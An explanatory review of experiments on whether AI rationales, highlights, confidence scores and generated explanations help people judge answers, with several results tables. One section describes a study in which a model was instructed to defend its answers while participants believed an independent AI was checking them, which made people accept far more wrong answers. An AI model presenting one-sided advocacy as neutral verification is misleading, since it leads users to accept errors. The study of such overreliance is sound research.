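A free-text rationale can do well in such a test just by stating the answer. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, measured how often this happens in CoS-E and ECQA, two sets of human-written explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions. They showed people the five answer options and the rationale but not the question, and people still picked the correct answer for 43% of 100 CoS-E rationales and 78% of 100 ECQA rationales. For example, a rationale stating that Mexico is a large coffee producer makes "mexico" the obvious choice over "diner" or "canteen", even without the question.

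Sun and colleagues also asked raters to compare CoS-E and ECQA rationales directly on 120 questions, showing them each question, its correct answer and both rationales. The raters judged that 30.0% of the CoS-E rationales and 85.8% of the ECQA rationales provided background knowledge that could help someone answer. They judged that 43.3% of the CoS-E rationales and 83.3% of the ECQA rationales revealed the answer. Many ECQA rationales therefore did both, whereas a typical CoS-E rationale just combined the question with its answer.

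These figures are opinions about usefulness, since nobody answered the questions with and without the rationales. The ratings also depended on what the raters were comparing. In a second round, Sun and colleagues paired the human-written rationales for the same 120 questions with rationales from T5, a language model of the time. Raters found background knowledge in about 46% of the CoS-E rationales and 63% of the ECQA ones. The gap between the two sets shrank from 56 points to 17, although the human-written rationales had not changed. Agreement between raters was modest in the first round, with a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters) of 0.43 for background knowledge and about 0.3 for revealing the answer.

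Sun and colleagues don't consider revealing the answer a fault in an explanation meant for people, since explanations naturally lead to their conclusions. In CoS-E and ECQA, the conclusion is always the correct answer. But a system's rationale reveals the system's own answer, so it could mislead the reader when that answer is wrong. Automatic scores such as REV and RORA are designed to discount revealed answers, but a person's accuracy on the original question includes the effect of seeing the answer.

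### Answering before and after seeing the rationale

Joshi and colleagues measured usefulness by whether a rationale changed people's answers. Five crowd workers answered each question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer at each stage and sorted the rationales into three groups:

- "useful" if the answer was wrong before and right afterwards
- "not useful" if the answer was wrong afterwards, whatever it had been before
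- "unsure" if the answer was right both times

The table gives the results for StrategyQA's yes/no questions, with models that were already old or small by 2023.

| Model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| T5-3B | 18.1% | 35.2% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| T5-Large | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% |

Of the three models, T5-Large answered the most questions correctly but wrote the fewest useful rationales. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, about 15% of the models' rationales were useful and 55% were not.

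The paper's main finding, that only about 20% of rationales were useful, is GPT-3's result on StrategyQA. This figure understates how often the rationales corrected a mistake, because it includes questions that people had already answered correctly. At most 46.1% of the questions (the useful and not useful groups together) had a wrong majority answer at the start, so GPT-3's rationales corrected at least 44% of those. The exact share is unknown because the "not useful" group combines people who stayed wrong with people whom the rationale misled. One potentially misleading rationale, for a question about whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with 50 Cent. The correct answer is no.

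A rationale can help people answer correctly even when it is false. In one example, people were asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. They changed to the correct answer, yes, after reading that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries. The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who gave up the wrong one became correct, and some people may have changed their answer only because they had a second chance. A group that answered twice without a rationale would have shown how often that happens.

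Joshi and colleagues then had raters judge eight properties of the StrategyQA rationales. No single property was associated with correct answers. Rationales helped most when they were grammatical, factually valid and concise, added new information, distinguished between the possible answers and revealed the answer, but even then the estimated odds of a correct answer were only slightly better than even. The other two properties, a clear connection to the model's answer and the absence of irrelevant made-up content, did not help. Among pairs of properties, being grammatical and revealing the answer gave the largest estimated improvement, but the uncertainty was more than twice the size of the estimate. The raters also agreed poorly on most properties, so this is weak evidence about how to write a good rationale.

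In a more promising test, Joshi and colleagues showed people the rationale for one question and asked them another. For example, a rationale might give the areas of the Moscow Kremlin (68 acres) and Disneyland (85 acres) to explain why the first would fit inside the second. The new question is whether the Kremlin is bigger, and the answer is no. Someone who learned the two areas from the rationale will get this right, but someone who only picked up the original "yes" will not. People generally did better on the new questions after reading rationales from the "useful" group, and often did worse after reading those from the "not useful" group.

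### When ratings and usefulness diverge

Such experiments are expensive, so it would help if ratings predicted their results. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) measured utility as the accuracy of another model, a BERT classifier that read each question, one answer option and an explanation. No people answered questions with the explanations' help, so the paper doesn't show whether ratings predict how much explanations help people.

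Kunz and colleagues compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained one only to write explanations and the other to choose answers as well. Three of the paper's authors rated 200 examples from ECQA by answering yes/no questions.

| Measure on ECQA | Trained only to explain | Trained to explain and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation favours the given label | 51% | 32% |
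| Factually correct | 44% | 33% |
| Valid reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| Adds new information | 13% | 21% |
| BERT's accuracy with the explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The raters clearly preferred the first model's explanations, but BERT did equally well with either model's after training on explanations of the same kind. Without explanations, its accuracy was 33.8%. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the second model's made-up statements gave BERT useful hints, though they did not test this. For a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts known to be fake, the first model sensibly rejected the option "painful memories" because it is not a feeling. The second model strangely claimed that someone who fears embarrassment is a bad person, but the word "embarrassed" may have pointed BERT towards a better option.

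Human-written explanations raised BERT's accuracy to 94.5%, although the raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of them. Some just stated that an option was not correct, which can help a classifier choose but gives a person no reason to believe the answer. On e-SNLI, the second dataset, the two models' explanations got similar ratings and were about equally useful to BERT. The study shows that people's ratings are a poor guide to what helps a particular classifier, but it can't show whether the same ratings would predict what helps a person.

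### Five formats for the same answer

A rationale may also help someone correct a system. *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared five rationale formats on questions about passages from two datasets, Quoref and PubMedQA. Quoref questions require the reader to work out who or what a phrase refers to. PubMedQA questions are about medical research, and the participants for these worked in healthcare. The system, gpt-3.5-turbo, first wrote a rationale and then answered from the question and rationale alone.

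The first experiment used 98 Quoref questions and 111 PubMedQA questions that the system had answered wrongly in all five formats. Participants explained where each rationale went wrong and how to fix it, without stating the correct answer. The system then revised the rationale and answered the question again. Malaviya and colleagues excluded feedback that revealed the answer anyway.

| Format | What the reader sees | Quoref answers corrected | PubMedQA answers corrected |
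|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | Sentences from the passage, with unclear references filled in | 30% | 15% |
| Annotated report | Quoted phrases, each with an inference | 38% | 20% |
| Procedural | A plan made of fixed operations | 39% | 9% |
| Subquestions | A series of smaller questions | 37% | 14% |
| Decision tree | Yes/no questions with the outcome of each branch | 38% | 17% |

On Quoref, the four formats that show some reasoning did better than quoted sentences alone, but differed little from one another. On PubMedQA, the annotated report did best and the fixed operations did worst. One participant objected that a study of vitamin D deficiency had no control group. That point is easy to add to a free-text inference, but hard to express as an operation such as extracting a sentence.

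Participants found it easiest to give feedback on the quoted sentences, perhaps because missing information is easy to describe, but this feedback was the least effective on Quoref. On PubMedQA, the system incorporated it into the revised rationale 71% of the time, more often than for any other format, but corrected only 15% of the answers. How easy people find a format to criticise therefore doesn't show whether their criticism will be effective.

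In the second experiment, 40 people rated the formats on Quoref and 44 on PubMedQA. They rated how well each format helped them understand the system's reasoning and how likely they were to trust its answer. The annotated report did well on both datasets, as did the procedural format on Quoref and subquestions on PubMedQA. Participants said they most valued quotations from the passage and depth of reasoning in a rationale.

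However, all the answers in the second experiment were correct, so a format that made people trust every answer would have done as well as one that helped them trust only the right ones. Quotations also need checking, because the system sometimes invented quoted text when it revised a rationale. The system was also less accurate with the preferred format on Quoref, where it initially answered 60% of questions exactly right with annotated reports and 70% with no rationale.

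### Predicting the model's next answer

The third kind of test measures whether a rationale helps predict the model's answers to other questions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages can't answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. A predictor saw the model's answer to the first question and predicted the model's answer to the second, once without a rationale and once with one.

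The predictor was a language model, GPT-5-mini, not a person. It predicted the answers of three small models released in 2024, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows how much each kind of rationale raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer.

| Rationale for the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
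| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| A justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| A fluent rewrite of the influential text | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Hong and Roth found the influential text with a program that alters parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. Quoting the resulting sentence in a fixed template worked much better than having another model rewrite the evidence fluently. They repeated the test for one of the three models with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning again helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points.

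Much of this gain came from information about the passage rather than the particular model. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning, its predictions improved by 24.0 points for Llama's answers and still improved by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Changing the question reduces the advantage of a rationale that reveals the first answer, but the rationale can still contain most of the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the rationale already states that the passage doesn't mention such an office, so the predictor could see that the model would decline to answer.

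Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match what people would do. Their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), did test people, using StrategyQA questions and explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Participants saw a "robot" answer a question and were instructed to predict its answer to a follow-up rather than give their own view. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and model judges.

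In the StrategyQA study, step-by-step reasoning helped the model judges no more than a justification written afterwards. The average gains were 30.2 and 31.5 points, respectively, with a weaker judge, and 14.9 and 15.6 with a stronger one. The large advantage on SQuAD may therefore depend on having a passage, or on the models under study. The stronger judge gained about half as much from the same explanations because it could already predict more answers without them. A gain in simulatability therefore partly depends on how much the predictor still had to learn, and experts and beginners might benefit from different rationales.

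A person can correctly predict a system's answer without noticing that it is wrong. Suppose a system answers that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and participants must predict its answer to a reworded version of the question. A participant who trusts the first answer will predict 30, and so will one who has read to the end of the highlighted sentence and knows that the correct number is 15. If the system repeats its mistake, both participants will have predicted correctly, but only the second would reject the answer.

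## Experiments on error detection with highlighted or extracted evidence

In error-detection experiments, participants judge whether an answer is right, and each group receives a different amount of evidence. Four such experiments, from 2020 to 2025, used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In three, highlighted or extracted evidence improved people's judgements. In the fourth, highlights made people faster but also led them to accept more wrong answers.

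### Highlighting in a passage the reader already has

To test their QED format, Lamm and colleagues asked 354 native English speakers in the United States to judge 100 answers to real Google queries. Everyone saw the question and the passage, with the answer highlighted. One group of 121 saw no other highlighting. A second group of 117 also saw highlighting on the sentence that justified the answer. The remaining 116 saw both of these highlights, plus others linking phrases in the question to phrases in the sentence that supposedly referred to the same thing.

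Lamm and colleagues chose difficult cases. The 50 wrong answers were ones that a 2019 system had been confident about, although the passage contained no answer. The 50 right answers were in the passage, but it had not been confident about them. One wrong answer depended on treating the White House and a state capitol building as the same place. In another case, the question asked about people over 50, but the sentence gave the number of people over 65.

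The researchers made the highlights by hand. For a wrong answer, they linked the phrases that would have to match if the answer were right. In the White House example, these links showed the reader exactly where the mistake was. The study therefore tests how much a well-made explanation can help, and a real system's highlights might be worse. The paper mentions no bonus for accuracy.

| What was highlighted | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
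|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 67.5% | 90.4% | 55.7% |
| Answer and sentence | 69.7% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 70.2% | 90.6% | 50.3% |

Even with the fullest highlighting, raters accepted half of the wrong answers. Most of the gain in accuracy came from highlighting the sentence. Adding the linked phrases lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by another 2.6 points, but it also lowered the rate for right answers by 1.8 points, so some of its effect may have been to make raters more reluctant to accept answers in general.

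The 14,115 judgements were not independent, because each rater judged many answers and many raters judged each answer. Lamm and colleagues therefore used a mixed model, which allows for some raters being more accurate and some questions being harder. It estimates the log-odds of a correct judgement, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of being correct. For a wrong answer with no extra highlighting, the estimate was −0.31, or a 42.3% chance that a typical rater would catch the error. Linked phrases added 0.25, which raises the chance to 48.5%. The estimated probability that this effect was zero or negative was 1.5%. Sentence highlighting added 0.15, with an 8% probability that the effect was zero or negative.

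Lamm and colleagues also report that the linked phrases significantly lowered accuracy on right answers. The raw percentages show this drop only in comparison with sentence highlighting, since the group with no extra highlighting scored 90.4%, about the same as the group shown linked phrases. Differences between questions affected accuracy more than any of the highlighting did. Their standard deviation was 0.90, over three times the effect of the linked phrases on the same scale.

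### Calibrated confidence as a baseline

A system can also help people judge its answers by showing only its confidence in them. González and colleagues compared this simpler aid with evidence from Wikipedia. Because neural networks often produce poorly calibrated probabilities, the researchers first had to calibrate the system's confidence so that answers given with 60% confidence would be right about 60% of the time.

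They used temperature scaling, which divides the system's raw scores for its candidate answers by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the top answer gets a probability of 67% without scaling. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 51% without changing which answer comes first. Researchers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit the system's record of right and wrong answers.

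The experiment had seven groups of 75 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong, and the researchers left the first four out of the analysis as practice. Workers could not look anything up, and the researchers monitored whether they left the page. On top of $10 in basic pay, workers earned a bonus of 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer. Accepting therefore paid off on average only if an answer was more likely right than wrong. The total bonus could not fall below zero.

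Five groups listened to a voice assistant and two read from a screen. Every group that received evidence also received the calibrated confidence and the title of the Wikipedia article.

| What participants received | Presentation | Correct judgements | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 s |
| Answer and confidence | Spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 s |
| The same plus a paragraph | Spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 s |
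| The same plus a written summary | Spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 s |
| The same plus a sentence | Spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 s |
| The same plus a sentence | Displayed | 74.7% | 10.4 s |
| The same plus a paragraph | Displayed | 77.6% | 16.1 s |

González and colleagues found that confidence alone raised accuracy by 10.9 points and a spoken sentence added another 7.5. Both improvements were significant at p < 0.01 in a mixed model with separate baselines for workers and questions, after correction for multiple comparisons. If they had compared the sentence only with the bare answer, they would have attributed all 18.4 points to the sentence.

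The same paragraph helped much more on the screen than when read aloud. A reader can skip ahead or go back to a phrase, while a listener has to follow 30 to 40 seconds of speech and remember the relevant part. Nearly 65% of listeners found the spoken paragraph too long, whereas over 85% of readers found the displayed one the right length. The spoken paragraph was not significantly better than confidence alone, and the displayed paragraph was not significantly better than the single displayed sentence.

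The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, making them as long as the sentence but with more information. Listeners did worse with the summary than with the sentence, perhaps because it was denser. The published version of the study, *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), reports this difference as significant. Its preregistered hypotheses include the prediction that the summary would beat the sentence. The 2020 version instead lists the prediction that the summary would beat confidence, and the data supported neither prediction.

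No group saw only the answer and confidence on a screen, so the 9.5-point difference between the displayed paragraph and spoken confidence combines the effect of the evidence with any effect of reading instead of listening. The comparison between the spoken sentence and spoken confidence avoids this problem because both were spoken.

The published version criticises Lamm and colleagues for not comparing their highlights with showing raters the system's confidence. That comparison would have been valuable, but it would have needed different questions. The QED study chose wrong answers that its system was confident about and right answers that it was not confident about, so seeing the system's confidence would probably have misled raters.

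Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. In every group given the system's confidence or evidence, at least 80% found the responses helpful. This share differed little between most of these groups, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 78%. About half of those who heard only the answer also called the responses helpful.

### What misled people

People accepted largely the same wrong answers whatever kind of evidence they received. In each group with evidence, about 50 questions accounted for most of the errors, and about 40 of these were common to all the groups. One annotator sorted the errors into three types.

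- Plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60–65% of errors. The biography of Saint Anthony, offered in answer to the question about the patron saint of adoptive parents, is an example.
- Word overlap accounted for 30–35%. The baseball sentence shares the words "teams" and "National League" with the question.
- Prior belief accounted for 3–5%, as when people accepted "femur" in reply to the question of where the longest bone is.

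The categories overlap, since the baseball sentence is also plausible, and a second annotator might have divided the errors differently. The femur case is also debatable, because many people would accept "femur" as an answer.

Some of these errors are more surprising given the system's stated confidence, which was only 37% for Saint Anthony and 17% for the femur. Under the bonus scheme, anyone relying on confidence alone should have rejected both answers. Those who accepted them either ignored the low confidence or gave more weight to the evidence or their own knowledge. For the baseball answer, the stated confidence was 60%, so both the confidence and the matching words favored accepting a wrong answer.

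The choice of questions also affected how useful the evidence was. González and colleagues removed cases where the system was right but its evidence was irrelevant. One such question asked who plays Oscar in *The Office*, and the evidence described Oscar Nuñez only as a Cuban-American actor and comedian. After this, irrelevant evidence always meant that the answer was wrong. Outside the experiment, someone who assumed this would reject some right answers. The researchers also removed cases where the answer was of the wrong type, such as a place when the question asked for a date. Many of those errors would have been easy to catch.

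### Notes that let a sentence stand alone

Among participants who read the displayed paragraph and gave usable suggestions, 40% wanted the important parts highlighted. But a highlighted sentence often depends on the text around it. For example, one passage tells how the goddess Astarte fell in love with a young man named Eshmun. The sentence that answers the question of who revived him, "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun", does not name her.

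Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022), in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, added the missing information in square brackets, so that the sentence begins "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". This is called decontextualising markup, because it lets a reader understand the sentence without its context. The brackets also show which words come from the source and which the system added. Their system works in three steps:

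1. It goes through the passage sentence by sentence and adds notes, using the earlier sentences and their notes as context. It has not yet seen the question.
2. It reads the question and selects a short stretch of the annotated passage as the rationale.
3. It answers from the question and rationale alone, without access to the rest of the passage.

Adding the notes often made an insufficient rationale sufficient. On Quoref, where unclear references are common, the system answered 68.2% of questions exactly right from rationales with notes and 51.9% from rationales without them. A similar model that read the whole passage reached 80.4%. On SQuAD, where sentences depend less on their context, the notes made no difference.

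Notes can also be missing or incomplete. For the question of who Fran's son is, the system selected a sentence from a summary of *A Christmas Carol* that describes Fran as the mother of Scrooge's nephew, but it added no note naming the nephew. The system works forward through the text, so it cannot explain a reference to someone whose name appears only later. The average Quoref passage also has about 32 notes, which is a lot to read.

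To test whether the rationales helped people, Eisenstein and colleagues chose 470 Quoref questions for which three versions of the system gave the same answer. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. Raters saw the full passage, the passage with the rationale highlighted, or the passage with both highlighting and notes. Each question received 18 ratings in each condition. Raters worked on sets of five questions, completed at most six sets and stayed in one condition. They report no bonus for correct judgements.

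Raters took a median of 322 seconds per set with the plain passage, or about 64 seconds per question. Highlighting saved 21.2 seconds per set and highlighting with notes saved 36.2, or only about 4 and 7 seconds per question. Both savings were significant in a mixed model that allowed for differences between raters and for their experience with the task, but the difference between the two kinds of rationale was not (p ≈ 0.13).

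Accuracy also improved, by 0.24 in log-odds with highlighting alone and by 0.16 with notes. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 75% or 73% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two gains was again not significant, so there is no good evidence that the notes made people more or less accurate than highlighting alone. The notes clearly helped the system more than the raters, perhaps because the raters could find Astarte's name in the passage themselves.

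### Highlighted reasoning under a time limit

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) studies "highlighted chain of thought", in which a language model first repeats the question, including any passage, and marks the key facts. The model then answers with step-by-step reasoning and marks the statements that use those facts. The reader sees each fact and the matching statements in the same colour.

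Sixty-three students each judged ten responses from a pool of 60 right and 60 wrong ones, all written by language models from 2024. Some responses answered arithmetic problems. Others answered questions about passages from the DROP dataset, and these questions often require counting or calculation. One group saw the responses with highlights, and the other saw the same responses with the highlights removed. The students had two minutes per question and could not use scratch paper or outside sources. The paper mentions no reward for accuracy.

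| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights reduced the average time by 24%. They also made people more likely to accept answers, by 5.7 percentage points for right answers and 17.4 points for wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, overall accuracy fell from about 75.5% to 69.7%.

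Nguyen and colleagues report averages and standard deviations but no statistical model. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants and the groups were about equal in size, the standard error is roughly 6 points for the change on right answers and 7 for the change on wrong ones. Under these assumptions, the increase in accepted wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement on right answers could easily be.

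One scoring rule may have exaggerated the difference. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded that the student had judged the answer incorrect. The slower group probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones. But to explain the whole difference on wrong answers, timeouts would have had to affect about 38% more of that group's judgements. That seems too many for a group that averaged 62 seconds, so the rule probably explains only part of the result.

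Some of the accepted errors suggest how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter of a football game. The model highlighted two, of 46 and 19 yards, and answered "two". The passage also mentions a 37-yard field goal that ended the game, but the model did not highlight it. A student who checked only the highlighted text would find that it matched the answer.

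Highlights show where the numbers in a calculation came from, but not whether the calculation is complete or correct. In one arithmetic example, the highlighted facts were correct but the model left out a step. Arash has 90 yen towards a festival that costs 420 yen, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model worked out the club's share, 84 yen, but didn't subtract it, so it answered that Arash needed another 330 yen instead of 246. In another example, the model gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

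The linked phrases in the QED study gave more information about errors, because Lamm and colleagues had designed them to show the assumption behind each answer. This may explain why the two kinds of highlighting had opposite effects on wrong answers. That explanation is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits.

### What participants could already read

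The experiments also differed in what the comparison group could see. In the studies by Lamm, Eisenstein and Nguyen and their colleagues, every participant had the source text or the full problem, and the highlights only directed attention within it. In González and colleagues' study, participants without evidence had no passage at all, so a sentence from Wikipedia gave the participants who received one information they could otherwise get only from memory.

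The missing passage probably helps explain why González and colleagues found a larger gain. Adding a spoken sentence to the confidence score raised accuracy by 7.5 points, while Lamm and colleagues' fullest highlighting raised it by 2.7. But the two studies used different questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing passage.

The more relevant comparison depends on what a product would show without the highlighting. A voice assistant usually gives no source text, so the question is whether it should read some out. Someone checking a contract or a medical report already has the document, so highlighting is worth adding only if it makes the check faster or more accurate. Extracting text can also help with long documents. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people using a tool that retrieved relevant passages did about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster.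 The study found more overreliance when a language model explained whether the text supported the answer.

People also seem to value the evidence itself. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), evidence was participants' most important consideration, whether or not the system gave an explanation.

### Better discrimination or readier acceptance

Evidence can lead people to accept more right answers just by making them more willing to accept any answer. To test whether they have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, one can subtract the percentage of wrong answers they accept from the percentage of right answers they accept. This gap is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything, and 100 points for someone who judges every answer correctly. When half of the answers are wrong, overall accuracy is 50% plus half of the gap.

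| Study | Evidence added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamm and colleagues | Sentence and linked phrases | 90.4% to 90.6% | 55.7% to 50.3% | 35 to 40 points |
| González and colleagues | Spoken sentence | About 76% to 85% | 40% to 34% | 36 to 51 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Coloured highlights | 78.8% to 84.5% | 27.8% to 45.2% | 51 to 39 points |

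González and colleagues did not give numerical acceptance rates for right answers, so the rates in the table are calculated from their overall accuracy and the acceptance rates for wrong answers. The spoken sentence improved judgements of both right and wrong answers, which is the clearest sign in these experiments that people got better at telling them apart. The spoken paragraph and summary also led people to accept more right answers than confidence alone did, but not significantly fewer wrong ones.

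The overall improvement with Eisenstein and colleagues' rationales suggests a wider gap between how often raters accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Their model accounted for whether each answer was right, but they did not report the effect of highlighting separately for right and wrong answers, so raters may have accepted more of both.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, highlights narrowed the gap and made people more willing to accept answers. People also decided faster, but they may have saved some of that time by checking less.

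### When fewer answers are wrong

Many systems in ordinary use are right far more than half of the time, and this can change which display gives the higher overall accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it as

P = M × H_c + (1 − M) × H_i

where M is the share of the system's answers that are right, H_c is how often people accept right answers, and H_i is how often they reject wrong ones. With their figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the system is right more than about 75% of the time. They applied the formula to 17 datasets and estimated an average gain of 3.3 points. On SpartQA, where the models were right 47% to 72% of the time, the estimate favoured showing no highlights.

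Part of the estimated gain comes from the models rather than the readers, because the highlighting method often made the models' answers more accurate and Nguyen and colleagues used a separate value of M for each method.

Suppose instead that the answers are the same with or without highlights, and that 900 of 1,000 are right. At the rates in the experiment, people without highlights would accept 709 right answers and 28 wrong ones. With highlights, they would accept 760 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Overall accuracy would rise from 78.2% to 81.5%, but the number of wrong answers accepted would increase by more than half.

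The highlights lead people to accept about 51 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. They help if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, as in González and colleagues' bonus scheme. Readers are better off without them if the harm is more than about three times the good.

These calculations depend on people accepting answers at the same rates when errors are rarer, an assumption that none of the four experiments tested. People who have seen a system give many right answers may check the next one less carefully. Lamm and colleagues' raters knew that about half of the answers were wrong and still accepted 70% to 73% of them, so people who expect few errors might accept even more.

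## Experiments comparing generated explanations with source text

A generated explanation can save the reader more work than a highlight does, because a model has already searched the source and drawn a conclusion from it. The reader then depends on the model for both steps. Several experiments have given some participants an explanation and others the source text to measure what people gain and lose by relying on the model.

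### The full article, three paragraphs or an explanation

*To Believe or Not To Believe*, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) of the Australian research agency CSIRO, reports the most direct comparison. The 162 participants, all in the United States, each checked 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. For each article, the answers covered where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

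On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Some errors were easy to spot, such as placing a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta instead of Scotland. Others were harder to spot, such as an answer that gave a 35% rise in breeding success when, according to the article, giving predators other food cut nest predation from 53% to 22%.

Three groups of 54 participants received different kinds of help. The first group could scroll through and search the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword-matching program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation and could not open the article.

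| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Irons and colleagues found no significant differences in overall accuracy between the groups (p = 0.08), and the groups were about equally confident. The explanation group accepted significantly more than 70% of the answers, the share that were correct, and the paragraph group accepted significantly fewer. The explanation group also caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

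The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accept and *w* the share of wrong ones, then

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3w

Subtracting one from the other gives w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, w is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60. Participants with an explanation therefore accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the full article, and about three times as many as those with the paragraphs.

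Overall accuracy barely showed this because most answers were right. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the observed rates, accuracy would have been about 82% with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation. The 70% benchmark can also be misleading. The full-article group came close to it only because the wrong answers they accepted roughly balanced the right ones they rejected.

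For short answers, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, the full-article group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group, but its advantage over the paragraph group was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a list of threats, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers they could not fully confirm. This analysis by answer type was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

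### An advocate introduced as a checker

In this experiment, Irons and colleagues instructed the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right, so the explanations were not neutral assessments. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

Participants, however, were told that another AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. People who believe that a second system has checked an answer have a good reason to accept it, so the experiment shows how people respond to an advocate they take for an independent checker. Participants might have accepted fewer errors if they had known the model's instructions, or if the model had been free to disagree.

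On the other hand, the 60% estimate includes cases where the model refused to defend a wrong answer and its explanation revealed the error. People therefore probably accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers that the model did defend. The paper does not report how often the model refused.

Participants who saw explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs. However, they trusted the system that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the paragraph group.

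Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's judgements on an article if the participant had not opened the full text, or had looked at the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the article's five answers. The results therefore apply only to people who use the help they have. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the dataset, and professional curators might be harder to persuade.

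### When the explanation is wrong

An older experiment separates the cases where the explanation was right from those where it was wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged claims about facts in Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were true. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations using ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and it reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

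The experiment had five groups of 16 participants, and each participant judged 20 claims. The table shows the share of correct judgements, split by whether the verdict in the model's ordinary explanation was correct.

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
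| Retrieved paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with paragraphs (73%), and both were well above the 59% accuracy of people who saw only the claim. People took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, which was worse than people who had no help.

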